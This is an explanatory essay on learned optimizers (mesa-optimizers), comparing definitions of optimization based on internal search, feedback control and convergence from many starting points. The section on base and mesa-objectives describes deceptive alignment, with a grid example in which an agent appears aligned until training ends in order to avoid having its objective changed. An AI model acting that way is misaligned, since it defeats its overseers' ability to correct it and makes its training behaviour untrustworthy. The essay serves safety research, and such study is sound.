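# How common are learned optimizers? Definitions of search, the compression argument and minimal circuits

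## Training, search and the idea of a learned optimizer

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained machine-learning model that runs an optimization process. The training algorithm searches for a model that scores well on some goal, and the resulting model, when it runs, searches for outputs that score well on its own goal. AI safety researchers became interested in the idea because the two goals can differ. They disagree about how often ordinary training would produce such models, in part because they mean different things by "optimization".

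### Training as a search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, also called weights. Programmers write an objective, which scores the network's outputs on examples or in a simulated environment, and use a training algorithm to find parameters that score well, rather than setting them by hand. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would improve the score, shifts them all a little in the better direction, and repeats this, often many thousands of times.

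Training is a search in the plain sense. Each setting of the parameters amounts to a different program for turning inputs into outputs, and training moves through the space of these programs toward better ones. Because it changes the parameters only in small steps, it may never reach some excellent programs.

Training searches for a network that performs well, but the network it finds need not do any searching itself. An image classifier, for example, computes a label from pixels through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) says that such networks in general do no optimizing. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns from rewards for its actions), does optimize. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and uses that tree of predictions to rate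 its possible next actions. TreeQN's designers built in the tree search, but the paper uses it to illustrate how a sufficiently flexible network might learn to do something similar through training alone.

They therefore separate what training optimized a system to do, its "purpose", from what the system itself optimizes for, its "goal", if it has one. Every trained network has a purpose, and so does a bottle cap, which has no goal. In their view, a network also has a goal only if it searches internally through candidates and scores them, though other definitions exist. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019), an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, distinguishes "optimised" from "optimising", and likewise reward, the score that training uses, from utility, the score that a system itself maximizes.

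*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a reinforcement learning agent during training, but that the finished agent generally optimizes something else. Reward and utility are easy to confuse in this setting because it is natural to suppose that an agent trained on reward will aim at reward. A later note to the essay limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choice of actions directly, without learning a model of its environment.

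### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

The 2019 paper supplied the terms that most later writers use. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select a model. If that model is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among possible outputs. The prefix "mesa" is a counterpart to "meta". Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a meta-optimizer sits above a training process and optimizes it, while mesa-optimization occurs a level below, when the model that training produces develops an optimization procedure. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a small agent inside it, and the term applies only if what the network computes amounts to optimization.

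Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores in training. The behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it more formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's actions to a reward function that would explain them.

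The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which all the doors are red. The base objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that instead gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same score in every training maze, so the two cannot be distinguished by their training scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, get lost, or navigate competently to the red objects. In the last case, its skill at navigation has carried over to the new maze, but its objective no longer agrees with the base objective. The paper calls a mesa-optimizer "robustly aligned" if its objective keeps agreeing with the base objective in new conditions, and "pseudo-aligned" if the two agree on the training data but not reliably beyond it.

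The agent's behaviour in the maze does not show that it is an optimizer. A planner that ranks routes by whether they end at something red would head for the red object, and so might a set of reflexes that turn the agent toward red. An observer would infer the same behavioural objective in both cases, but only the planner has a mesa-objective. Even when a system is certainly an optimizer, its behaviour may not reveal which objective it has. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An optimizer that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight would both press the button as often as they can.

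A model is deceptive if it behaves well in training for reasons that do not hold afterwards, and so later acts against its designers' aims. Read loosely, this definition covers even the red-seeking agent, which finds doors only as long as they are red. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned with a narrower case, "deceptive alignment", in which the model behaves well because its planning takes into account that training would otherwise change it.

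They illustrate it with a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can alter the agent only after the first and second. If the agent goes to B in either of those rounds, training replaces its objective with the base objective. Suppose the agent's picture of its situation includes all of this. Going to B in the first round yields only one visit to B, because the altered agent then goes to A in every later round, whereas going to A in the first two rounds and B in the last three yields three visits. The agent therefore achieves more of its own objective by appearing aligned until training ends.

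The plan benefits the agent only under three conditions, which the paper lists. The agent's objective must extend across parameter updates, the agent must have some model of the objective that training selects by, and it must expect the threat of modification to go away. If any of these fails, the agent gains nothing by waiting to pursue its objective. The grid shows that this kind of agent would have a reason to deceive, but not how likely training is to produce one.

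### Evolution as the usual analogy

Most introductions to the subject use biological evolution as an analogy. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Most organisms do no optimizing themselves; a plant, for example, carries out routines that selection tuned in advance. Humans also plan, and planning can produce behaviour with no precedent in the history of selection, such as building computers. Few people choose plans by how well they spread their genes, and some decide to have no children. In this analogy, human brains are mesa-optimizers with a mesa-objective different from the base objective.

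Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated than their sketch, and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof". A later critique, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, goes further. It rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness as technically incorrect verbal shorthand, and argues that the case from evolution, if it is evidence of anything, is weak evidence that AI systems will keep the values they were trained on. A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison, arguing that the lesson holds despite the differences between gradient descent and natural selection, because the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivations.

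That dispute is about which goals an optimizer ends up with. Evolution is much weaker evidence about how often optimizers arise. It shows that a blind selection process can produce a system that plans, but not how often this happens, and if one counts species, plants are evidence against optimizers being common. Hubinger and colleagues themselves also point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly and so favors compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly.

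The analogy also gave the field its first term, "daemon". Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, in *Mesa-Optimization*, trace a similar idea to a mailing-list message that Wei Dai sent in December 2003. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Optimization daemons*, which they date to "probably" 2016, used "daemon" for an optimizer that can form inside a system under heavy optimization pressure, and described humans as daemons of natural selection. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word for a goal-directed process that makes good predictions only while doing so serves its own ends, and asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues proposed replacing the term because, they argued, it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations that could mislead. "Mesa-optimizer" has been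 the standard term since, though "inner optimizer" is occasionally used.

### Length, speed, size and optimization power

Many programs can fit the same training data, and a training process tends to pick some over others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. Arguments about whether the bias favors learned optimizers usually depend on the length, speed or size of the competing programs.

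Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a fixed constant. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has a description length of about a million bits, because there is almost certainly no much shorter program that prints it.

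A simplicity prior is a preference for short programs, and a speed prior is a preference for programs that take few steps to run. For example, two programs might look up a name in an alphabetical list of a million. One reads from the top and may need a million comparisons. The other opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, which takes at most 20 comparisons. Both programs fit in a few lines, so a simplicity prior hardly distinguishes them, but a speed prior favors the second, which is 50,000 times faster in the worst case.

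A circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops, where each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates. Four gates can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1: an OR of the inputs, an AND of the inputs, a NOT on the output of that AND, and a second AND that combines the OR and NOT outputs. A chain of 999 copies of this circuit, with 3,996 gates in total, can check whether an odd number of 1,000 inputs are 1. An ordinary program can do this with a short loop, however many inputs there are. A circuit needs separate gates for every repetition, so a small circuit is more like a fast program than a short one. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that performs it to a given standard.

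A different quantity measures how much a search has achieved. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed to take all possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and ask what share of them is at least as good as the outcome that the process reached. The reciprocal of that share, in logarithm to base 2, is the optimization power in bits:

optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached)

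A process that lands among the best 1,000 of 1,000,000 outcomes has hit a one-in-a-thousand target. This is about 10 bits, or log2(1,000), because each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

The formula's result depends on the preference ordering and on how outcomes are counted. It also doesn't account for effort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest peak among many. If the two summits are equally rare, the measure gives both tasks the same number of bits, although the second seems much harder. Another commenter, on the original essay, noted that without counting resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this by reserving "intelligence" for efficient optimization, measured as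 optimization power divided by the resources used. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats his measure as one proposal among several.

The number of bits also doesn't indicate where the optimization took place. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized once, when they wrote it, and the machine optimized again in every game. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same distinction to neural networks. A given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimization, which can come from training, as it finely tunes the network's rules, or from the trained network, as it chooses each action. The network is a learned optimizer to the extent that it does the optimization itself while running.

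### Separating the questions

Discussions of learned optimizers tend to conflate several questions, including what counts as a learned optimizer and whether training favours them. The red-seeking agent shows why the definition is not trivial, since the planner and the bundle of reflexes can take the same path through the same maze. How likely training is to produce a learned optimizer can also change with the definition, even if the facts about networks don't. Many more networks qualify if they only have to reach some target reliably than if they have to search internally over candidates.

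A learned optimizer need not be deceptive, since a network could search through chess moves using exactly the objective that its training rewarded. An argument that search is common therefore doesn't show that deception is common, and a training process proven never to produce deception could still produce search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They acknowledged that without a general and precise definition of "optimizer", it would be hard to evaluate whether any given model was one.

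## The view that an optimizer is a system that searches internally

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define a system as an optimizer if, while it runs, it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

On this view, an optimizer must meet three conditions. There must be a space of candidates, which can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. The system must search that space for candidates that do well. And the system must contain the standard by which it judges them. A car's navigation software meets all three, since it considers routes, calculates a travel time for each, and returns the quickest. A road sign may send drivers down the same road, but the sign doesn't compare routes, since whoever put it up did that beforehand.

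Gradient descent and planning algorithms are both optimizers on this definition. A bottle cap is not, though the person who designed it was, because they searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count, because it perfectly achieves the objective of doing exactly what it does. Knowing this isn't useful, which is one reason they don't define optimizers by behaviour.

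### The case for looking inside

The bottle cap example comes from a 2018 argument by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, who credits the example to the researcher Abram Demski. Filan was worried that people might write programs containing optimizers without realizing it. An engineer might use reinforcement learning to train a controller that earns high reward, unaware that the controller picks its actions by searching for those that score well on some other measure. If that measure has tracked the reward closely so far, nothing will look wrong until the engineer deploys the controller somewhere new.

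Filan therefore wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's source code before running it. He thought much of the point of defining optimization is to avoid running systems that optimize unexpectedly. This counts against definitions based on how an observer predicts a system. One such definition calls something an optimizer if nobody can usefully predict it mechanically, but anyone can predict it by assuming that it nearly maximizes some objective. An observer with the source code can calculate what the program will do, so the program would no longer qualify. One critic accepted this kind of conclusion and argued that optimizers exist only in the observer's mind, much as bubbles in boiling water look alive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Filan replied that he fully understood UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and that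 it still seemed to him to be an optimization algorithm.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave a different reason for looking inside. He argued that estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like internally. If a planning network and one that relies on reflexes score equally well in training, as they could in the red-door mazes, one can't tell from their scores why training would produce one rather than the other. The outcome depends on training's inductive bias, for example towards simpler networks, and simplicity is a property of the mechanism. The two networks may also act very differently in an unfamiliar maze, and that behaviour is what matters for safety.

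Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour and that researchers could say very little about the internals of networks, so it might be easier to predict that training will yield systems that behave like optimizers. Hubinger agreed with both points, but answered that behaviour in training can't distinguish two models that behave identically there and differ internally. This is a good argument for caring about internal differences, but it doesn't show that search is the difference to look for, and nobody could check most networks for search at the time. When Filan asked how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said "I have no idea", though he guessed that most were not. He suspected that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was mainly a grab bag of heuristics, even though it clearly looked like it was trying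 to win.

### Comparing the world with and without a system

In 2018, Filan mainly criticized definitions that compare outcomes. On these definitions, a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. He counted definitions by Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld among them.

A bottle cap seems to pass this test. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill. Under Yudkowsky's full definition, the cap isn't an optimizer, because it is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something that optimizes. Filan accepted that this excludes the bottle cap but was uneasy about the criterion. A system can fall short of its objective in complicated ways that are still easy to predict from its source code, and he thought such a system should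 count as an optimizer.

His other example was his liver, which is too complex for the same answer to work. If his liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Evolution shaped it to support digestion and keep him alive, and its effect on his income is a by-product.

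One proposed repair was that the comparison identifies things "downstream" of an optimizer, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver. Filan answered that natural selection and the Earth's crust would then count as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer hotels without either of them. The proposer then required the optimizer to come earlier in the chain of causes, and acknowledged that the definition would need further conditions.

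Filan later found cases where definitions of optimization fail in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses a method from a debate about moral responsibility. In a Frankfurt case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided otherwise. She seems responsible, although she couldn't have done anything else.

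In Filan's version, he is playing Go reasonably well, imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make him likelier to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he disappears or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would therefore improve his side's chances. By the comparison test, he isn't optimizing to win, although he is searching for winning moves exactly as the 2019 definition describes. Filan thinks a definition by Alex Flint, based on whether a system reaches its target from many starting points, handles this case better, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

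A commenter defended the comparison approach by questioning what Filan's goal was. If Filan cared only about his side winning, then failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming in his optimization, but he might still have been optimizing hard for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. This reasoning could make every object an optimizer of whatever it happens to do, so the commenter required that the goals be simple.

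The same commenter pointed out a problem with this. Suppose a woman has spent her life in a room with a button and has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. An observer who infers her goal from the effects of her actions would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To infer her goal correctly, the observer has to know what she believes. That requires information from inside her head, so the comparison is no longer a purely external test.

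The liver and the Go player are strong evidence that doing better than absence is neither sufficient nor necessary for optimization in the sense that concerns Filan. They are weaker evidence about what should replace that criterion. Filan suggested that a better theory would refer to the algorithm a system runs. His example was gradient ascent, which he recognizes as optimization because each step slightly improves its objective. In a later review, he still endorsed his argument but wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a mechanistic definition that avoided the counterexamples.

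Yudkowsky's current wording draws on both approaches. His reference entry *Optimization*, which he edited in May 2026, calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process" whose outcomes are easy to predict if we suppose that something steered them toward a target. The entry then describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans.

### Selection and control

Demski thought the 2019 definition was too narrow, and in *Selection vs Control* (2019) he divided optimization into two kinds, selection and control. His standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate solution and gets feedback on how good it is. The candidates improve over many rounds, and only the final one matters. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect where the heat is and its guidance system adjusts the fins,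 but the missile flies only one path, and each turn affects which turns are possible afterwards. *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with an imaginary device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, so the user could find the target by trying different places.

The difference affects how one measures optimization. A selection process has an explicit set of candidates and an explicit score, so its output is fairly easy to compare with a randomly chosen candidate. A missile has neither, so an observer who says that it hit a small target has to decide which other paths it might have taken and what an unguided flight would have looked like. The comparison definitions that Filan criticized depend on the same kind of judgement, and the Go example works by changing what would have happened without changing anything the player does.

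Demski sorted several systems by these ideas. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does neither selection nor control in any interesting sense. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants resemble very complicated thermostats because they achieve complex goals with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile might have a simple model of the world that includes an explicit target, yet calculate its course from formulas rather than by comparing alternatives. It would then have no goal in the 2019 sense, although it reasons explicitly about how to reach its target.

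From the outside, a chess program is a controller, because it has to play each game well and every move counts. It also contains a selection process, because it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations. Demski considered search inside a controller the best known way to build a very powerful one. He also thought that systems become "agent-like" at some point before that stage.

The table compares how the three tests classify these examples, given the goal in brackets.

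| System and supposed goal | Goal does better than if the system were absent | Steers toward the goal using feedback | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap (water stays in) | Yes | No | No |
| Liver (high bank balance) | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat (steady temperature) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided missile (hit the target) | Yes | Yes | No, if it uses only formulas |
| Chess program (win) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
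| Go player with a master standing by (win) | No | Yes | Yes |

Demski did not manage to define the distinction between selection and control precisely. He first considered saying that selection gets perfect feedback on each candidate, but gradient descent often works from noisy estimates and still seems like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered saying that in selection, earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are. That would count a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds as doing selection, but Demski regards this as a control problem because every pull costs or earns real money. He thought the best candidate was that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But evolution is clearly selection, and it never stops to produce a final result.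 He suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system, and said that he was probably still somewhat confused.

Demski later applied the distinction to trained models. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, as the 2019 definition requires. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, including a thermostat-like strategy or a set of memorized interventions. Every mesa-searcher that steers effectively is therefore also a mesa-controller. Demski argued that equally effective searchers and controllers are equally concerning because they have the same consequences. If controllers without search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier problem, but that doesn't justify leaving them out.

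The researcher Richard Ngo objected that this broad category covers any highly competent policy, and asked what would fail to qualify. He would rather call such systems competent policies and say separately whether they search. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as a question-answering system that gives each answer without considering anything beyond that answer, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia either. Ngo's objection affects any estimate of how common learned optimizers are, because if every competent policy counts, successful training produces them almost by definition, and we learn little about how a system works by classifying it as one.

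The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, an essay from 2026, distinguishes selective systems, whose behaviour a process has selected for its results, from predictive systems, which are guided by predictions of how to get those results. Under this distinction, gradient descent is selective and a program that searches the Connect Four game tree is predictive, whereas Demski puts both gradient descent and game-tree search under selection.

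### Search, representation and coherent goals

The 2019 definition leaves unclear which methods count as "search". Demski describes a continuum that starts with brute-force search over a large space of strategies. Next are searches that use shortcuts to decide what to try, followed by methods such as Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. Calculus can sometimes give the answer directly, though this still takes more computation than a decision tree. At the far end, a lookup table retrieves a stored answer. The definition clearly includes brute force and excludes the lookup table, but it gives no cutoff between them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses "search" more broadly to mean general problem solving, which puts the cutoff in a different place.

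Gradient descent is not a clear example of search. One commenter on *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* observed that it keeps adjusting a single setting of the parameters, rather than accepting or rejecting candidates from a pool. Another replied that one could view it as choosing among all the small steps available at each point. If that counts as search, then much computation that only adjusts a quantity in response to feedback might count too.

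Requiring an explicit objective raises a similar difficulty. On AXRP, Filan gave Hubinger the example of a programmer who wants to get through a maze quickly and writes a program with two variables. The variable "my_utility" measures the length of a path, and "my_maximizer" holds a function that finds the minimum. The program applies "my_maximizer" to "my_utility" and returns the shortest path, although the variable names suggest that it looks for the longest.

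Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of what the utility variable contains, and that someone who could read only the variable names would be badly misled. This seems right, but it means that finding an objective requires both locating a stored quantity and knowing what the rest of the program does with it. A neural network has no variable names, only numerical weights, and the same quantity could serve as a goal, a prediction or an intermediate result depending on how later calculations use it.

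Filan pointed out that real optimizers often fail to maximize what their programmers intended. The objective could be whatever the program labels as one or whatever the program actually achieves, but the second option comes close to defining goals by behaviour. Hubinger responded by limiting the term "mesa-optimizer" to models with a relatively coherent search process and objective. He accepted that many models have neither, and that some of those could still be a concern.

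Demski suggested that explicit representation might be a useful criterion even without search. A system might store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine them to act, as the missile with formulas does. He argued that such a system could be misaligned in a consistent way, whereas a system that had only learned one bad habit would have little reason to learn others that served the same goal. He didn't think this criterion was enough to replace the broader worry about mesa-controllers, but he thought it might be the definition researchers could build a successful theory on.

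Hubinger and colleagues recognized part of this problem in a footnote. They ultimately worry about optimization toward some "coherent but unsafe objective", and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Search may not be necessary, because a system such as the missile can pursue one target consistently by formula. It may not be sufficient either. A network could contain a routine that searches for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². The routine has candidates, a search and an explicit objective, but it only finds a square root of 2.

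## The view that an optimizer is a system that reaches its target from many starting points

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the universe "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". It must do this from any point in a broad range of starting configurations, even if disturbed on the way. His definition requires neither search nor a stored objective.

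That range is the basin of attraction, a term from the study of dynamical systems, whose states change over time by fixed rules. A configuration is the complete arrangement of a system at one moment, and the target set is the small group of configurations in which the system ends up. Flint treats the system as closed, so it includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it changes. For example, a house under construction and its builders are part of the same system.

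Optimizing systems differ in robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. They also differ in retargetability. Flint calls a system retargetable if some very small physical change would give it a new target while keeping it an optimizing system. Other writers generally use the term for systems with a goal input that someone can change.

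### From a ball to a liver

A ball rolling in a valley is about the simplest system that qualifies as an optimizer on this view. Its basin contains every combination of position and velocity that leaves it too little energy to cross the surrounding ridges, and its target is the lowest point, where friction eventually brings it to rest. The ball still reaches that point if it is pushed back up the slope, but not if it is kicked over a ridge or the valley is filled in. It is barely retargetable, because changing where it comes to rest requires reshaping the valley.

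A thermostat, a heater and a room together converge on a target temperature, though a thermostat alone does not. With the dial at 20 degrees, the basin is the set of room temperatures from which the air will return to about 20. The system can withstand an open window unless cold air comes in faster than the heater can warm it, but a power cut or a stuck sensor stops it from converging. Turning the dial to 17 changes the target and leaves everything else working, so this system is much more retargetable than the ball.

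Flint also discusses a program that calculates the square root of 2 by gradient descent. Suppose the program stores an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.01 times the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2). It moves from 1 to 1.04, or from 3 to 2.16, and any start between 0 and about 5.2 leads to 1.414. A start at 10 is outside the basin. The first step overshoots to −29.2, the second to about 964, and the estimate then grows in magnitude without limit. If someone overwrites the estimate with 4 halfway through a run, the program still reaches 1.414. Most changes to the code would break it, though changing x² − 2 to x² − 3 makes it calculate the square root of 3.

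A tree qualifies as an optimizer under Flint's definition, which doesn't require a system to represent its target. The target is a mature tree, and the basin includes seeds and saplings with enough soil, water and light. A tree can lose a branch and grow another, but it will usually die if someone cuts a ring of bark from all the way around the trunk.

A satellite orbiting high enough to avoid air resistance moves constantly but doesn't qualify as an optimizer. After a nudge, it stays in a slightly different orbit, so different starting points don't converge and there is no basin. In a low orbit, drag will bring the satellite down from many different starting orbits, much as friction brings the ball to rest.

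The two remaining cases are Filan's counterexamples to definitions that compare the world with and without a system. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but Flint points out that it would not put back a water molecule that someone moved outside. The water ends up inside only if it starts there, so the starting set is no broader than the target set. The liver fails a similar test, because it would do nothing to refill Filan's bank account if a thief emptied it. Filan might work more or spend less, so he and his surroundings may form an optimizing system for his bank balance. Liver failure would break that system, but so would many other things.

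### Whole systems and their parts

This approach lets researchers test for optimization without finding an objective in a network's weights. They could start the red-seeking agent at many points in a maze, move it partway through a run, add walls, and record how often it still reaches something red. A planner and a set of reflexes would count equally as optimizers if they recovered equally well. Learned optimizers are therefore probably more common under Flint's definition than under the 2019 one.

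Optimization by this definition is also a matter of degree. An agent that recovers when someone moves it but gets stuck behind a new wall is less robust than one that also finds a way around the wall. A base language model, which has learned only to continue text, is a weak optimizer by this standard because different opening words can lead it to produce completely different text. The Go program AlphaGo heads for a win from a very wide range of positions.

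The main drawback is that the definition doesn't identify which part of a system does the optimizing. In Filan's Go example, the player, the standby master and the board together reach a win very robustly, but we can't infer from this that the player is the one choosing the moves.

*Optimizer*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, argues that an optimizing system need not contain any particular thing that does the optimizing. Where such a thing does exist, the page suggests finding it by comparing two states that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, this is good evidence that the optimization can be attributed to that region.

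This test brings back both of Filan's problems. A man may restore his bank balance with a working liver but will not without one, so by this test the liver counts as an optimizer. If the Go player is removed, the master takes over and still wins, so the player does not count as one, even for moves he worked out himself. These problems matter for AI because a trained network always runs within a larger system. If a network and its user together reach a target reliably, the user may be doing most of the steering.

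### Drift, grouping and clever bottle caps

Chantiel, a commenter on Flint's essay, objected that the definition seems to cover water evaporating from an upturned bottle cap. The cap ends up dry from a wide range of starting amounts of water, which looks like convergence on a target. Chantiel pointed out that a rule against processes that increase entropy, or disorder, might also exclude people and robots, because they give off heat when they work and so increase the entropy of their surroundings. The rule might not even apply to water in a sealed container, where the vapour might condense into a puddle with the same entropy as the original water.

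Flint clarified that his own example was a cap on a bottle, and largely accepted the point about evaporation. He said that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system, as a ball rolling downhill is, although neither has anything resembling agency. *Defining optimization*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, also accepts that systems that settle into a stable state are optimizers, and reserves "agent" for the more interesting ones.

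This is consistent, but it requires a definition of an agent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. This is very close to Flint's definition of optimization, and it would be hard to exclude the ball without a further condition. One such condition could be that no short formula describes the agent's behaviour. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), which takes mesa-optimizers as its starting point, discusses this idea and notes that it conflicts with viewing agents as optimizers. An ideal optimizer would also be predictable, so a rule that excludes the ball for being simple might also exclude the systems that worry people most.

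A related difficulty is that the target looks small only if we group states in a certain way. When the ball comes to rest, its energy becomes heat in the ground and air. In classical physics, different starting states of a closed system never lead to the same final state, so someone who could track every molecule would find as many final states as starting states. The ball's many starts lead to one end only if we describe the system by the ball's position and ignore the heat. This seems reasonable for a ball, but the definition doesn't provide a rule for choosing the description. *Defining optimization* raises a similar point about ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over all the available states, and concludes that optimization in such systems can only be temporary.

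Size is also hard to define when there are infinitely many states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that can start from any positive number and ends close to the root. A tiny interval around the root contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, so the target is no smaller than the basin if size means the number of states. Size can instead be measured by assigning probabilities to the starting points, but the result depends on the probabilities chosen. Even with finitely many states, it is unclear whether a target that leaves out only one of them is small enough for the system to count as an optimizer.

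One commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. People probably couldn't remove it, whereas anyone can unscrew an ordinary cap. The commenter suggested that the genuine optimizer is the one that fulfils its role in a much larger set of circumstances, including hostile ones. Another commenter asked how to count and weight circumstances, and observed that boulders outperform people at some tasks in most realistic conditions. Staying in place is one such task. Breadth of circumstances distinguishes the two caps, because the superintelligent cap succeeds wherever the ordinary one does and in many other circumstances, but this test doesn't provide a single scale for comparing unlike things.

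### Measuring optimization in bits

John Wentworth describes optimization as pushing the world from many possible starting states into a few. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he treats this as compression, because optimizing a system reduces the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. He regards Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's measure as two formalizations of the same idea.

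The researcher Alex Altair kept Yudkowsky's measure but replaced the count of outcomes with probabilities. His *Draft: Introduction to optimization* uses an ordering of states from worse to better and a prior, which is an observer's probability for each state. It defines:

absolute optimization of a state = log2(1 / probability of a state at least that good)

The relative optimization between two states is the difference between their absolute optimization, measured in bits. For example, suppose someone tosses three coins and prefers more heads. Three heads has a probability of 1/8, which gives 3 bits. At least one head has a probability of 7/8, which gives about 0.2 bits. Going from one head to three therefore takes about 2.8 bits of optimization.

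Altair's example of a simple optimizing system is a crater on a foggy planet. Space probes that land on its slopes roll to the bottom. An observer who can't see the crater might put the chance of a probe ending up that low at one in a thousand, so the result would count as about 10 bits. If the observer had a map and put the chance at 90%, the same result would count as only 0.15 bits.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that, by this reasoning, nothing is an optimizer to someone who knows everything. Altair answered that the measure is how surprising a result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. He also distinguished the measure from the definition, which is that a system's state moves up an ordering. He compared the measure to length, which is a way to measure objects but not what defines them.

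His answer requires a default distribution that describes the world without the optimizer, and another commenter thought that finding it was "the entire problem, basically". A taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, but to build that into the default, we must already know what makes tasks hard. Demski makes a similar criticism in *Meaning and Agency*. He suspects that any algorithm for constructing the default would need an "agency detector" to remove the agent from its model of the world and keep the rest. If so, the measure would be a way to check agents we have already found.

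Altair's formula also scores a single run, without testing whether the system would recover from a disturbance. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, he proposes comparing a run with the average result from many starting conditions, and says this allows a more precise treatment of bottle caps. One reader was surprised to see caps discussed there, because they thought a cap fails to be an optimizer for lack of robustness, since it stops keeping the water in when its environment changes.

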